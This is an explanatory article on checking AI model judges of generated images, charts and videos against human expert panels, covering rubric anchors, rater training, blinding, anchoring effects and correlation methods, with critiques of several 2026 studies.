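# Checking Vision-Language Model Judges Against Human Expert Panels: Blind Double Scoring, Arbitration and Correlation

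## What is a model-graded metric, and what does checking it against experts involve?

A model-graded metric measures quality by having one AI model score the output of another. Many benchmarks for generated images, videos, charts and interfaces depend on one. The model being tested is the generator, and each of its outputs, such as an image, is an item. The model that scores the items is the judge. It is usually a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The judge scores each item against a rubric, a written set of criteria with a description of what earns each score.

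The judge's scores may have little to do with quality as people see it, so benchmark authors have human experts score a sample of the same items and report the correlation between the two sets of scores. Correlation ranges from -1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the scores fall on a rising straight line. How strongly a high correlation supports the judge depends on the details of the check, which vary a lot.

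### How a judge produces a score

The judge is normally a general-purpose model with a long prompt. For example, *ChartSync* (Yu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image-editing models can change a number in a chart and also redraw the shape that depends on it. If the label on a pie slice goes from 30% to 40%, the slice has to widen. For every item, the judge, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, receives the editing instruction, the rubric and three images: the original chart, a correct edited version rendered from altered plotting code, and the tested model's attempt.

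The rubric has three criteria: whether the text changed as instructed, whether the shapes changed to match, and whether everything else stayed the same. Yu and colleagues call the shape criterion the Visuo-Logical Consistency Score (VLCS) and give it four levels. An item gets 1.0 if every target shape moved in the right direction and matches the correct chart. It gets 0.5 if the match is partial (only one of two bars that needed to change did so properly), 0.25 if the shape moved the right way but by a clearly wrong amount, and 0 if the shape didn't move, moved the wrong way or vanished. They left out 0.75 because they saw no stable state between a strict match and a partial one that a judge could identify consistently.

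The judge outputs a score and a brief reason for each criterion in a fixed format, so a script can extract the scores. The generator's result is the average over all items. On a 100-point scale, the best generator in the study scored 83.71 for VLCS, and the best open-source generator scored 13.83.

Other benchmarks arrange the reply differently. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses a prompt that has the judge analyse the image first and finish with a line containing the score. In the ChartSync format the score comes before the reason. Language models write from left to right, so a reason that follows the number can't have shaped it, although the model may have done some hidden reasoning beforehand. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) restricts the judge to a single digit, which makes the reply trivial to parse and leaves nothing to inspect. For video, *Anti-Prompt* (2026) samples four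 frames per second, has the judge list observations tied to particular frames, and only then asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. (A glitch shorter than a quarter of a second can fall between two frames, in which case the judge has no chance of catching it.)

How well a judge agrees with experts depends a good deal on its rubric. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild a web page from a video of it, compares judges with and without a rubric. Without one, scores were higher and closer together, and the judges agreed with interface designers 59% to 67% of the time, depending on what material the judges received. With the rubric, agreement rose to between 77% and 87%.

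### Why benchmarks use judges

Researchers use a model as the judge mostly to save money and time. *MultiBanana* (2025), which tests whether generators can combine several reference images into one picture, has 3,769 tasks and describes human feedback at that scale as "prohibitively costly". At January 2026 prices, scoring one generator cost about $44 with GPT-5 as the judge or $29 with Gemini 2.5, which is around a cent per image.

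Expert labour costs much more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) reports paying 15 experts about $10 an hour, for a total of about $15,000, with a cap of 30 images per expert per day to limit fatigue. Those experts were writing questions and answers about each image, which is slower than rating it, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. Even if an expert could rate ten times as many images a day, one pass through 3,769 images would take that expert nearly 13 working days. A proper panel needs several experts, and they would have to repeat the work for each new generator.

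The automatic metrics that came before model judges also do badly on this kind of material. *GenExam* (2025) tests image generators on exam-style drawing tasks from several academic subjects. On these tasks, CLIP score and VQA score, two older measures of how well an image fits its text, failed to capture whether the drawings were correct, while a GPT-5 judge's scores tracked the experts' ratings well.

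### Where the check comes from

People were checking graders against panels long before these models existed. The problem first arose with school essays, which equally knowledgeable readers can mark very differently. In 1934 British researchers tried pooling ten teachers' marks for each essay, and from 1939 the county of Devon used four teachers per script in its school entrance examination. In a common American arrangement, two trained readers marked each essay independently, and a more experienced third reader marked it too if they differed by more than a point. In 1966 Ellis Page, who went on to build the first essay-scoring program, argued that computers could do the marking and predicted that a program would one day correlate better with each human marker than the other human markers did. Commercial essay-scoring programs arrived in the late 1990s, and a usual test, similar to Page's,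 was whether the program agreed with a human reader as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

The practice of averaging a panel's ratings comes from telecommunications engineering. Engineers there use the mean opinion score, which is the average of the ratings that viewers or listeners give a clip, usually from 1 to 5. They later built algorithms to predict that average and tested them against ratings from real viewers. In most judge studies today, the human reference score is also an average of a panel's ratings.

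Language-model judges, which grade text, came into wide use around 2023, and vision-language judges soon followed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, had several models grade written answers to questions about images. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, with an average correlation of 0.490 with human scores over 14 datasets. Google's Gemini reached only 0.304, mainly because it gave nearly everything about a 4 and seldom a 1 or a 2. More recently, in *VIF-Bench* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of 168 generated images, close to the 0.80 correlation among the human raters themselves. *ImagenWorld* (2026) also found its judge close to human consistency on most criteria, though not on visual defects. The tasks and raters differ too much for the rise from 0.49 to 0.78 to measure progress precisely, but there is little doubt that judges have improved.

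### One study from start to finish

Yu and colleagues ran a fairly typical check, and each step in it involved a choice that they could have made otherwise.

They first selected 200 outputs from across the generators they had tested. *GenExam* used 250 images from a single generator for its main comparison, and *MultiBanana* used 32 samples. Three experts independently rated each output from 0 to 100, taking into account the text, the geometry and the background. The judge scored those criteria one at a time, with only four to six levels for each. The experts worked blind, a term that covers several arrangements.

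Before relying on the ratings, Yu and colleagues measured how consistent the experts were with one another. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, and got 0.87. That is high. Next they had to turn three ratings into one reference score, and they took the average. (Where raters give yes-or-no answers a majority vote is the natural choice, and some studies call in an extra rater to settle large disagreements.)

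The last step was to correlate the reference scores with the automatic ones:

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with experts (r) |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Judge: shapes match the new data | 0.892 |
| Text edit success | Judge: text changed as instructed | 0.867 |
| Background fidelity | Judge: everything else unchanged | 0.845 |
| OCR F1 | Characters recovered by text recognition | 0.814 |
| SSIM | Structural similarity of the two images | 0.695 |
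| Overall Score | Average of the five above | 0.915 |

The largest number, 0.915, includes two measures that don't come from the judge's scoring. The judge's best result on its own is 0.892.

VLCS applies only to the 235 of the benchmark's 870 tasks that require a change of shape. If the 200 sampled outputs had the same mix, the 0.892 correlation rests on about 54 of them, though Yu and colleagues give no count. They read the figure as evidence that VLCS captures geometric accuracy as people perceive it. But the experts' ratings, as the study describes them, also covered text and background. The background score, which by design ignores the shapes that VLCS assesses, correlates with the same ratings at 0.845. The likeliest explanation is that generators that do badly on one criterion tend to do badly on the others, so a score for any single criterion will follow the overall impression fairly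 well. The study gives good evidence that the judge can tell better edits from worse ones, but much weaker evidence that it measures geometry in particular.

### True scores, rater error and validity

Why bother with three experts, or with the 0.87? The usual answer comes from test theory, and it starts from a very simple model:

rating = true score + rater error

The true score of an item is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of comparable experts. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests a fact about the chart that is independent of expert opinion, and the model contains no such fact. Rater error is anything that moves a rating away from that average, such as a slip, fatigue or a personal dislike of crowded legends.

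Now assume that the errors average out to zero, and that they are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Then the variance of the ratings (the usual measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation) is just the sum of two parts, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose true scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and rater errors have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so reliability is 400/500, or 0.8. The intraclass correlation estimates this quantity. Some forms of it describe a single expert and others the average of the panel, and Yu and colleagues don't say which they used. If 0.87 describes the average of the three experts, then one expert alone has a reliability of only about 0.69. Noise in the reference scores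 also limits the correlation that even a flawless judge could reach.

Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. If all three chart experts checked the printed numbers but never looked at the heights of the bars, they would agree almost perfectly and their reliability would be excellent. But their ratings would be close to useless as a measure of whether the chart is right. The formula would not reveal this problem, because a habit that all comparable experts share is counted as part of the true score, not as rater error.

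A judge study fully inherits this limitation. The correlation compares the judge with the panel, so if the panel overlooks something, a judge that also overlooks it will look better than one that notices it.

### Single outputs and whole generators

The ChartSync check is an item-level comparison because each output is one data point. Leaderboard readers, however, usually want to know whether the judge puts the generators in the right order. To check this, researchers compute the generator-level correlation by averaging the judge's scores and the human scores separately for each generator, then correlating the two sets of averages.

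The item level comes in two versions. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, set them out for machine translation, where the "items" are translated sentences. One can pool every score from every system into a single correlation. Or one can take each source sentence separately, correlate the scores of its competing translations, and average the results over all sentences. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes this second version, for *n* prompts, as

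r = (1/n) × Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the human and automatic scores of all the outputs for prompt *i*, and C is the correlation.

The choice can matter a lot. Dilanni and Deutsch deliberately include a metric that receives only the source sentence and never the translation it is supposed to score. On English-to-German data, its pooled correlation with human scores was 0.262, higher than the 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established translation metric. Presumably some sentences are harder to translate, and the metric's scores reflected that difficulty. Its correlation among translations of the same sentence was zero because it gave them all the same score. An image judge that responded to the difficulty of the prompt and ignored the picture could achieve a positive pooled correlation in the same way.

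Generator-level correlations tend to be higher than item-level ones, a pattern that *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) traces through earlier research on text metrics. The main reason is that averaging cancels error. If a judge is typically off by 20 points on a single image, and its errors are independent, its average over 100 images is typically off by only 2. Averaging doesn't remove any tendency to score all of one generator's images too high or too low.

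*VISTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating the text inside images, had two judges and a group of human annotators score the work of four generators on 440 images. The better judge reached a correlation of 0.9992 with the humans, and both judges ranked the generators exactly as the humans did. But that correlation is based on only four data points, one average per generator, and a random ordering of four generators would match the human ranking one time in 24. The same judge also scored all four generators too high, by 1.75 points on average. The four averages don't show how well it scored individual translations.

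## How are experts selected and trained to use the rubric?

A panel's ratings are a useful standard only if the raters can see what is good or bad about an item. Judge studies call such raters experts, a term they use for everyone from licensed clinicians to a benchmark's own authors. Training ranges from a short briefing to hundreds of practice items.

### Who counts as an expert

The knowledge a rater needs depends on the task. Nearly anyone can check that a generated poster shows the right date. Judging whether a chatbot responded well to someone in crisis takes clinical training, so *DistressBench* (2026) used three licensed clinicians. Three bar examiners marked the Thai law essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). Professional qualifications are convenient because outsiders can look up the requirements.

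No such licence exists for judging charts or interfaces, so studies have to rely on experience instead. The raters for *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark of written chart descriptions, were people aged 20 to 30 who had read and produced such descriptions before. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on charts that models draw by writing code, used ten computer science undergraduates. The *ChartSync* paper describes the people who rated its edited charts only as three independent experts, but it identifies the three people who checked the benchmark's reference charts as PhD-level AI researchers.

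Some authors do the rating themselves. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two authors made 664 yes-or-no rubric decisions, and their language-model judge matched them on 89.3%. Using authors as raters costs little and requires no training. But authors know which result would help the paper, and they can remember what they meant where the rubric is unclear. Their agreement with the judge is therefore weak evidence that an outsider would read the rubric the same way.

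Outside experts can be hard to find, though. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool for writing and applying rubrics, reports trouble recruiting rubric experts and checked its judge only on essay revision, with two English tutors. *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark on engineering diagrams, relied on one domain expert who scored 15 outputs, so the field's standards can't be separated from that person's habits.

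Credentials don't guarantee agreement either. The Thai examiners all had the same question, regulation and model answer, yet their Krippendorff's alpha over 15 answers was just 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions, the reliability of a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on most criteria. On one criterion it was 0.03, partly because the simulated clients put up so little resistance that the experts had few chances to observe the skill.

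*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a stricter way to choose experts. The organisers favour analysts, investigators and others whose conclusions are regularly challenged. Candidates score practice cases, some with settled scores and some ambiguous, and the organisers assess how carefully they reason rather than whether their answers match the organisers' own. Each panel also mixes professional and intellectual backgrounds so that the criteria don't encode one faction's preferences. This process seems worthwhile for contested subjects but probably excessive for checking the height of a bar in a chart.

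### Definitions and anchors

Training starts with what each criterion means, because experts can read a vague rubric correctly and still disagree. In an invented example, a rubric for concert posters might score "text quality" as 4 for excellent, 3 for good, 2 for fair and 1 for poor. Two experts then score a poster that has the right title, date and venue but is missing a letter from a sponsor's name in the small print. A concert promoter might give it a 4 because it tells the audience everything they need, while a proofreader might give it a 2 because it can't go to the printer with that error.

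An anchored version ties each score to something the rater can check, and adds an example:

| Score | Definition | Anchor example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every word is legible, correctly spelled and cleanly drawn | A poster with no faults in its text |
| 3 | Some letters are malformed, but every word is legible and correctly spelled | The "R" in "DOORS" has a broken leg |
| 2 | A word is misspelled or illegible, but the title, date and venue are correct and legible | "Halden Bank" appears as "Haldn Bank" |
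| 1 | The title, date or venue is wrong or illegible | "14 June" appears as "41 June" |

Both experts now have to give the poster a 2.

Small changes to a rubric's wording can have a large effect on agreement between raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a school testing rubric that originally awarded a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised rubric asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement by up to 30%. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* also warns about ambiguous wording in design work, where one designer may take "playful" to mean creative language and another bright colours. It recommends removing such ambiguities before the rubric goes into the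 judge's prompt.

Examples matter as well as definitions. Exam boards have long given markers anchor papers, which are real answers with agreed scores. A scoring project typically has only a few, and markers can struggle to match a wide range of answers to one or two samples. Borderline examples are probably the most useful, since raters seldom need help scoring a perfect poster.

### Practice, qualification and drift

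Raters then score practice items alone, before any discussion, to reveal where they differ. For example, in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of models that listen to voice assistants and rate them, three contractors who were new to the product each scored five practice sessions on eight criteria. They then met with a moderator, went through their disagreements one criterion at a time and settled how to read the unclear passages. After that, they scored the study's 209 recordings.

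They did not change the written anchors and kept only informal notes of what they had agreed. In any judge study, if the raters settle a question in a meeting and nobody writes the answer into the rubric, the judge does not receive it, and some of its apparent errors will come from missing instructions.

Raters then take a qualifying test. The organisers choose items with settled scores and set a pass mark, such as an exact match on 60% of items and a gap of no more than one point on 90%. The items have to be new to the raters, or the test will partly measure memory. They also need to cover the whole scale, because if most of them deserve a 4, a rater who gives everything a 4 could pass.

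Even a qualified rater can drift, gradually becoming stricter or more lenient. To catch this, testing organisations mix in responses that experts have already scored. If a rater averages 0.1 points above the known scores on the first day and 0.6 above them on the fifth, the organisation can retrain the rater, have the affected work scored again or, as Center for Assessment notes, dismiss the rater. Comparing raters only with each other can miss drift, because two raters who grow lenient at the same pace will still agree.

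### RoboJudge: four rounds of practice

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually full training protocol. Its benchmark tests judges on generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Each video gets one score from 1 to 5 for physical adherence (whether the motion is physically plausible) and another for instruction alignment (whether the video shows the requested task).

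The 20 graduate-level annotators went through four rounds of training, each with a pool of 100 practice videos. For each of the two scores, they also rated three smaller checks from 0 to 2 and wrote a short note of the evidence. They judged the physics without seeing the instruction, because a video of the wrong action can still obey the laws of physics. Reviewers compared the results with the rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

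Two annotators gave a video exactly the same score 32.8% of the time in the first round, 39.0% in the second, 38.3% in the third and 52.9% in the fourth. Agreement to within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1% over the four rounds, and the average gap between their scores shrank from 0.98 to 0.58 points. Two people choosing among five scores at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time.

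The training evidently helped, but most of the gain in exact agreement came in the fourth and last round, so stopping after three would have left the raters much less consistent. Even four rounds may not have been enough, since trained annotators still gave different scores nearly half the time. Ma and colleagues describe no pass mark. As a safeguard for the final benchmark labels, a second annotator reviewed each annotation and an expert made the decision.

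### Exposía: one set of guidelines, two groups

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) studied the grading of student research proposals in a computer science course. The items are texts, but the study is useful here because two groups of instructors scored the same 55 drafts using the same 36-criterion guidelines.

Nine instructors graded during the term. They scored the first proposals together and met every week to discuss difficult cases. Because the marks counted, they were told to resolve doubt in the student's favour. After the course, four people, one of whom had also graded during the term, graded the drafts again. They watched a recorded calibration video and talked with experienced term-time instructors, but were not told to favour the student.

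The term-time scores were higher by an average of 0.16 points per criterion, which adds up to nearly six points out of about 44 over the 36 criteria. The instruction probably accounts for part of the gap, but the two groups of graders also differed in seniority and calibration. Junior instructors graded 43 of the 55 drafts during the term, while senior staff did 47 of the 55 regradings. When both groups scored the students' reviews of each other's work, which also counted towards the final mark, the average gap was only 0.02. However, nearly everyone had the same score on many of the review criteria, which left little room for generosity. The design can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effects of seniority and calibration.

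The correlation between the two groups' scores averaged only 0.27 across the proposal criteria. Some of the disagreement arose because a few raters marked students down for not using the template when the students had only renamed a chapter heading. Raters also differed over whether a very short list counted as a methodology. Every disagreement over whether the metadata was present came from one instructor who had misunderstood the check, a mistake that a qualifying test might well have caught.

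Zyska and colleagues then gave the criteria and score descriptions to seven language models. All seven agreed more closely with the term-time group on the proposals. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement, for example, was 0.83 with that group and 0.78 with the other, on a measure that reaches 1 for identical scores and penalises large gaps more heavily than small ones. Both comparisons used the same model scores, so the difference came entirely from the choice of panel.

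### What training can take away

Training makes raters more consistent by reducing the number of things they can disagree about. This is clearly useful when they disagree because of a slip or an ambiguous word, but less clearly so when they disagree because one expert knows something another doesn't.

The promoter in the poster example now gives a 2 but may still think the poster does its job very well. Both experts followed a decision made by the person who wrote the anchors, which doesn't show that the proofreader was right. Likewise, the revised school rubric no longer covers whether an explanation is thorough. Raters can agree more easily on whether a concept is present, but thoroughness may have been what the teachers cared about. Center for Assessment says a revised rubric must still reflect the purpose and rigour of the question.

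It can be hard to know what training should correct. One of the Thai examiners averaged 4.67, while the other two averaged 6.33 and 6.30. Training could close most of that gap, but it isn't clear from the scores alone whether the strict examiner was unfair or had noticed weaknesses that the others missed. Checking raters against seeded items doesn't settle this, because the "known" scores come from the people who designed the training, and a rater with better judgment than theirs would fail the check.

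Training experts is still worthwhile, because a single rating with a reliability of 0.2 is mostly noise, even when the rater is distinguished. A sensible compromise is to train raters in what the rubric's words and levels mean, and also to ask them for a separate overall score and a note of any fault the rubric leaves out.

### When experts and judge share a rubric

Experts in these studies often use the same rubric as the judge. In *IChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark of code for interactive charts, three annotators marked each item as a pass or a fail using the judge's rubrics. Measured against the final human labels, 86% of the judge's passes were correct, and the judge passed 91% of the items that should have passed. In *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators can draw app screens, four experts applied the judges' criteria, and the correlation between the experts' and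 judges' scores averaged 0.97 over five generators.

Because the experts and the judge share a rubric, a disagreement between them is more likely to be about how to apply it. If the experts had used other criteria, a low correlation could mean either that the judge had applied its rubric badly or that the rubric was poor.

Training experts on the rubric makes their agreement with the judge less informative. Agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as trained people do, but not whether the rubric describes quality. The poster rubric above covers only text, so the experts and the judge will all give a 4 to a poster with flawless text and a hideous layout, and the correlation will look excellent.

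Experts may be given a model's draft scores as well as the rubric. In *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, two domain experts checked every decision in such a draft and corrected the scores against the evidence. Their final scores correlated at about 0.85 with the average of three language-model judges on 60 responses. Reviewers tend to stay close to a draft, so the correlation may well be higher than if the experts had scored the responses from scratch.

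*ChartJudgeBench* suggests that a shared rubric can hide disagreement. When the undergraduates accepted or rejected whole charts, their verdicts matched the benchmark's fixed criteria on 95.56% of reproduction tasks. When they chose between two charts, the match fell to 64.77% for visual style and 66.67% for colour consistency. The paper attributes this to casual observers missing subtle defects, but the criteria may instead penalise differences that people don't mind. Experienced chart designers who had never seen the criteria would have been better placed to show which explanation is right.

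The ChartSync check falls in between, because its experts gave one overall rating without using the judge's score levels. Their ratings therefore give only limited evidence about whether those levels follow an expert's general impression. A stronger design would have two panels of similar expertise, one trained on the rubric and one that never sees it. If the judge correlated at 0.9 with the trained panel and at 0.6 with the other, some of that drop would be noise, because untrained raters are less consistent. If the drop were larger than their inconsistency could explain, the untrained experts would be considering something that the rubric omits.

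## What must each rater not see?

Training deliberately gives every rater the same information. Once scoring starts, some other information has to stay hidden, because it could change the scores without telling anyone anything about the item. Researchers call this blinding. There are four things they can hide, and each guards against a different bias:

| Hidden from the rater | Bias it prevents | What could happen otherwise |
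|---|---|---|
| The other rater's score | Conformity | A rater who would have given a poster a 2 sees a colleague's 4 and settles on a 3 |
| The judge's score | Anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen | A rater who would have given 55 out of 100 sees the judge's 80 and gives 70 |
| The generator's identity | Reputation bias | A rater forgives a malformed letter from a famous generator but not from an obscure one |
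| The experimental condition | Expectancy bias | A rater who knows which posters came from the researchers' improved prompt finds improvements in them |

The last two are easy to confuse. A condition is whatever the researchers vary on purpose. If they run the same generator with an old prompt and a new one, hiding the generator's name does not hide which prompt produced a poster, because the name is the same for both sets.

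### What "double-blind" covers

In a double-blind clinical trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo. The patients need to be blinded because people who expect to get better often report feeling better.

Clinical trials blind patients so that their expectations don't affect the results, but a judge study has no patients to blind. Researchers who call such a study double-blind often mean that two raters scored each item without seeing each other's scores. Some also mean that the raters didn't know which generator produced each image.

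The label therefore covers very different studies. Two raters who work in separate rooms but see the generator's name on every image are blind only to each other's scores. If the raters don't know the generator but settle every score by discussion, they are blind in something like the clinical sense, but their scores aren't independent. A reader needs to know what each rater couldn't see, and until what point.

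### Why raters have to work separately

If two equally accurate raters make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of either rater's scores. In the earlier example, with a true-score variance of 400 and an error variance of 100, the correlation should be about 0.8.

Now suppose the raters talk while they work, and one convinces the other that crowded legends are a serious fault. Each is as inaccurate as before, but their errors now correlate at 0.5. The correlation between their ratings becomes

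(400 + 0.5 × 100) / (400 + 100) = 0.9

The researchers would report 0.9, although a single rater's reliability is still 0.8. The calculation counts the error that the raters share as a real difference between the items.

Averaging also reduces error less when raters' errors are correlated. If a single rater's error variance is 100, averaging three independent raters reduces it to 33. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to 67, and adding more raters with the same correlation can't bring it below 50. A panel that confers can therefore look more reliable than one that doesn't while producing a worse reference score.

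Raters can still discuss items afterwards. The researchers just have to save the separate scores first and calculate reliability from those.

### Hiding who made the item

Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, went to a lot of trouble to hide where their items came from. Audio description is spoken narration of what a video shows, for blind and low-vision viewers. The study used ten videos with three descriptions each: one by a volunteer, one by GPT-4o and one by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Three accessibility experts independently rated all 30 from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including accuracy and timing. (When all three gave different scores, the median became the reference score.)

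The experts saw the descriptions labeled only A, B and C, and the source behind each letter changed from one video to the next. If the letters had been fixed, an expert who disliked the first two descriptions labeled B might have expected little of the third, even without knowing its source. Each expert also received the videos in a random order, with the descriptions of each video shuffled so that no source always came first.

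Do and colleagues transcribed the volunteers' recordings, corrected the transcripts and had one synthetic voice read all 30 descriptions at a suitable pace. Hiding the labels alone would not have been enough, because the experts would have recognized a volunteer's description by its human voice within seconds. Using a synthetic voice meant the experts could no longer rate how well the volunteers spoke. That seems a reasonable trade-off in a study mainly about the content and timing of descriptions, but in a study of narrators it would have removed what the experts were meant to assess.

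The same precautions applied to the models that acted as judges. Nineteen of them rated the descriptions using the video and a text file that contained no information about the source. GPT-4o was one of the nineteen, so it rated some of its own descriptions.

Do and colleagues were less strict with the 21 graduate students who also rated the descriptions, for comparison with the models. An accessibility expert stayed with the students to answer questions as they worked. If the whole room heard an answer, it could have moved many ratings in the same direction, even if no student saw another's scores, and made the students look more consistent than they were.

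Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment closely related to the question of how much knowing the source matters. They had 162 people each use one of six chatbot models to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. For example, someone using GPT-5 might read that it was GPT-3.5.

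Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who had read a deflated one rated it 4.79. After three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved closer to the model's actual ability, but some of the gap remained. The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of what people produced, which depended on how capable the model really was. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but their results did not.

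These participants gave their general impression of a chatbot without a rubric. Trained experts who check each poster for misspelled words have much less room to be swayed by their expectations, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But removing a name from a file takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to risk the bias.

The quality scores in this experiment came from a GPT-5 judge, which Morabito and colleagues checked against five members of their own lab, with three people rating 54 submissions for each task. The raters didn't know which model a participant had used, what the participant had read about it or what score the judge had given. Hiding the description was important because the raters knew the general aims of the project. A rater who expected participants who had been oversold the model to do badly could have marked them down if the rater knew who they were. Outsiders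 who didn't know the aims would have been safer still, since people who know what a study is looking for may try to guess the conditions.

Under these conditions, the judge's agreement with the raters was modest. Morabito and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' average was 0.575 for the pictures, 0.171 for the messages and 0.156 for the acronyms. The raters didn't agree much with each other either, which is unsurprising for a question as subjective as whether an acronym is funny.

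### Hiding the judge's score

Seeing the judge's score can do far more damage to a validation study, because it affects the very number that the study reports. Suppose that experts working blind would correlate with the judge at *r*, and that the two sets of scores have the same spread. If each expert sees the judge's score and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it, the new correlation is

(*w* + (1 − *w*)*r*) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*)

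Suppose the raters' scores correlate with the judge's at *r* = 0.6. If the raters move their scores a quarter of the way toward the judge's, the correlation rises to 0.76, and if they move halfway, it rises to 0.89, even though the judge is no better.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, collected ratings before and after this exposure. In their benchmark, models answer questions from business-school cases, and a language-model judge marks each answer against a checklist. To test the judge, they recruited three annotators experienced in grading such cases.

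The annotators first confirmed that the question and the instructor's solution made sense. Each then wrote their own checklist before seeing the model's answer, and used it to grade that answer. The website showed them the automated checklist only after this grading, and then showed the judge's score and reasoning. It asked whether each was acceptable. At the end, the annotators compared the judge's work directly with their own.

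On the ten answers that all three annotators graded, their blind scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the judge's. Annotator and judge scores were within 10 percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of annotators, and the judge was more lenient by 6.4 points on average. After seeing the judge's scores, the annotators called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

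Some of this contrast is harmless. "Is this score acceptable?" is an easier test to pass than "What score would you give?", and a teacher who gave an answer 70 may also find 85 acceptable. An annotator may also have been right to change their mind after the judge's reasoning pointed out something they had missed. But anchoring or a fluent justification of a wrong score would produce the same pattern, and the study cannot separate these explanations. It could have done so by secretly altering some of the scores. If annotators accepted 96% of the real scores and 90% of scores that were 20 points off, their acceptance would mean very little.

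The 0.54 is much better evidence of how closely the judge follows human graders. It also tests the automated checklist, because the annotators graded without seeing it, like the panel proposed earlier that never sees the rubric. But the figure comes from only ten answers, so it could be much too high or much too low.

Patel and colleagues call their protocol blinded, and the annotators didn't see the automated checklist or score. But Patel and colleagues don't report whether the annotators knew which model had written an answer.

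### A blinded study with a correlation of 0.975

Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, also describe their human study as blinded. It tested EngJudge, which uses a vision-language model to score eight stages of a solution to an engineering problem, from assumptions to final answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and those of human experts, one of the highest figures in this literature.

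Nine engineering students each worked through four problems. For each stage, a student first marked the solution correct or incorrect without seeing EngJudge's verdict, so this step was blind. The website then showed the student EngJudge's score and the reasons for any penalties, and the student rated that score on a five-point scale from much too low to much too high.

The correlation comes entirely from the second step. The students never gave scores of their own, so Wasiq and colleagues constructed them from EngJudge's. They added 2 points if the student had called EngJudge's score much too low and 1 if slightly too low, left it unchanged if about right, and subtracted 1 if slightly too high and 2 if much too high. They kept the results between 0 and 10, then correlated them with the original EngJudge scores over 393 ratings.

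This procedure would give a high correlation almost whatever the students thought. If every student had called every score much too high, each "human" score would be EngJudge's score minus 2 (or 0, for the lowest ones), and the correlation would still be close to 1. Students who chose among the five options at random would also have produced an impressive figure. Random choices add an error with a variance of 2. If EngJudge's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, then, ignoring the limits at 0 and 10, the correlation would be

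3 / √(9 + 2) = 0.90

With a standard deviation of 4 points it would be 0.94. The average gap of 0.67 points between the two sets of scores has the same problem. The method allows no gap above 2, and random choices would average about 1.2, so 0.67 shows less agreement than it would seem to on a 10-point scale.

Anchoring adds to this. A student who would have given 3 points to a stage may see that EngJudge gave it 7, with a plausible list of penalties. Even if the 7 doesn't sway them, they can choose "much too high", which the study records as a 5, 2 points closer to EngJudge's score than their real opinion. If they drift towards the 7, they choose "slightly too high", which becomes a 6, or "about right", which becomes a 7. Each shift towards EngJudge's score brings the correlation nearer to 1.

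The most informative result is that the students called 48.9% of the scores about right, even after reading EngJudge's reasons. Wasiq and colleagues did not use the blind marks from the first step to calculate the 0.975. Those marks would have made a better test, because the researchers could have checked whether stages that the students marked correct received higher scores than stages they marked incorrect.

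A second comparison in the study has a similar problem. Six of the nine students preferred EngJudge's final score, which penalises later stages for earlier mistakes, to a plain average of the eight stages. Wasiq and colleagues call this a blind A/B comparison, but their screenshot captions describe students seeing the plain average first and then giving their opinion of the "dependency-based final score", so it isn't clear what was hidden from them.

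The two studies that hid the judge's scores from raters found correlations of 0.54 and, averaged over three tasks, 0.30, while the one that showed them found 0.975. The studies' tasks, raters and types of correlation differ too much to attribute the whole gap to blinding. Still, the 0.975 is the least informative about its judge, because the raters had seen the judge's scores.

### When raters can guess

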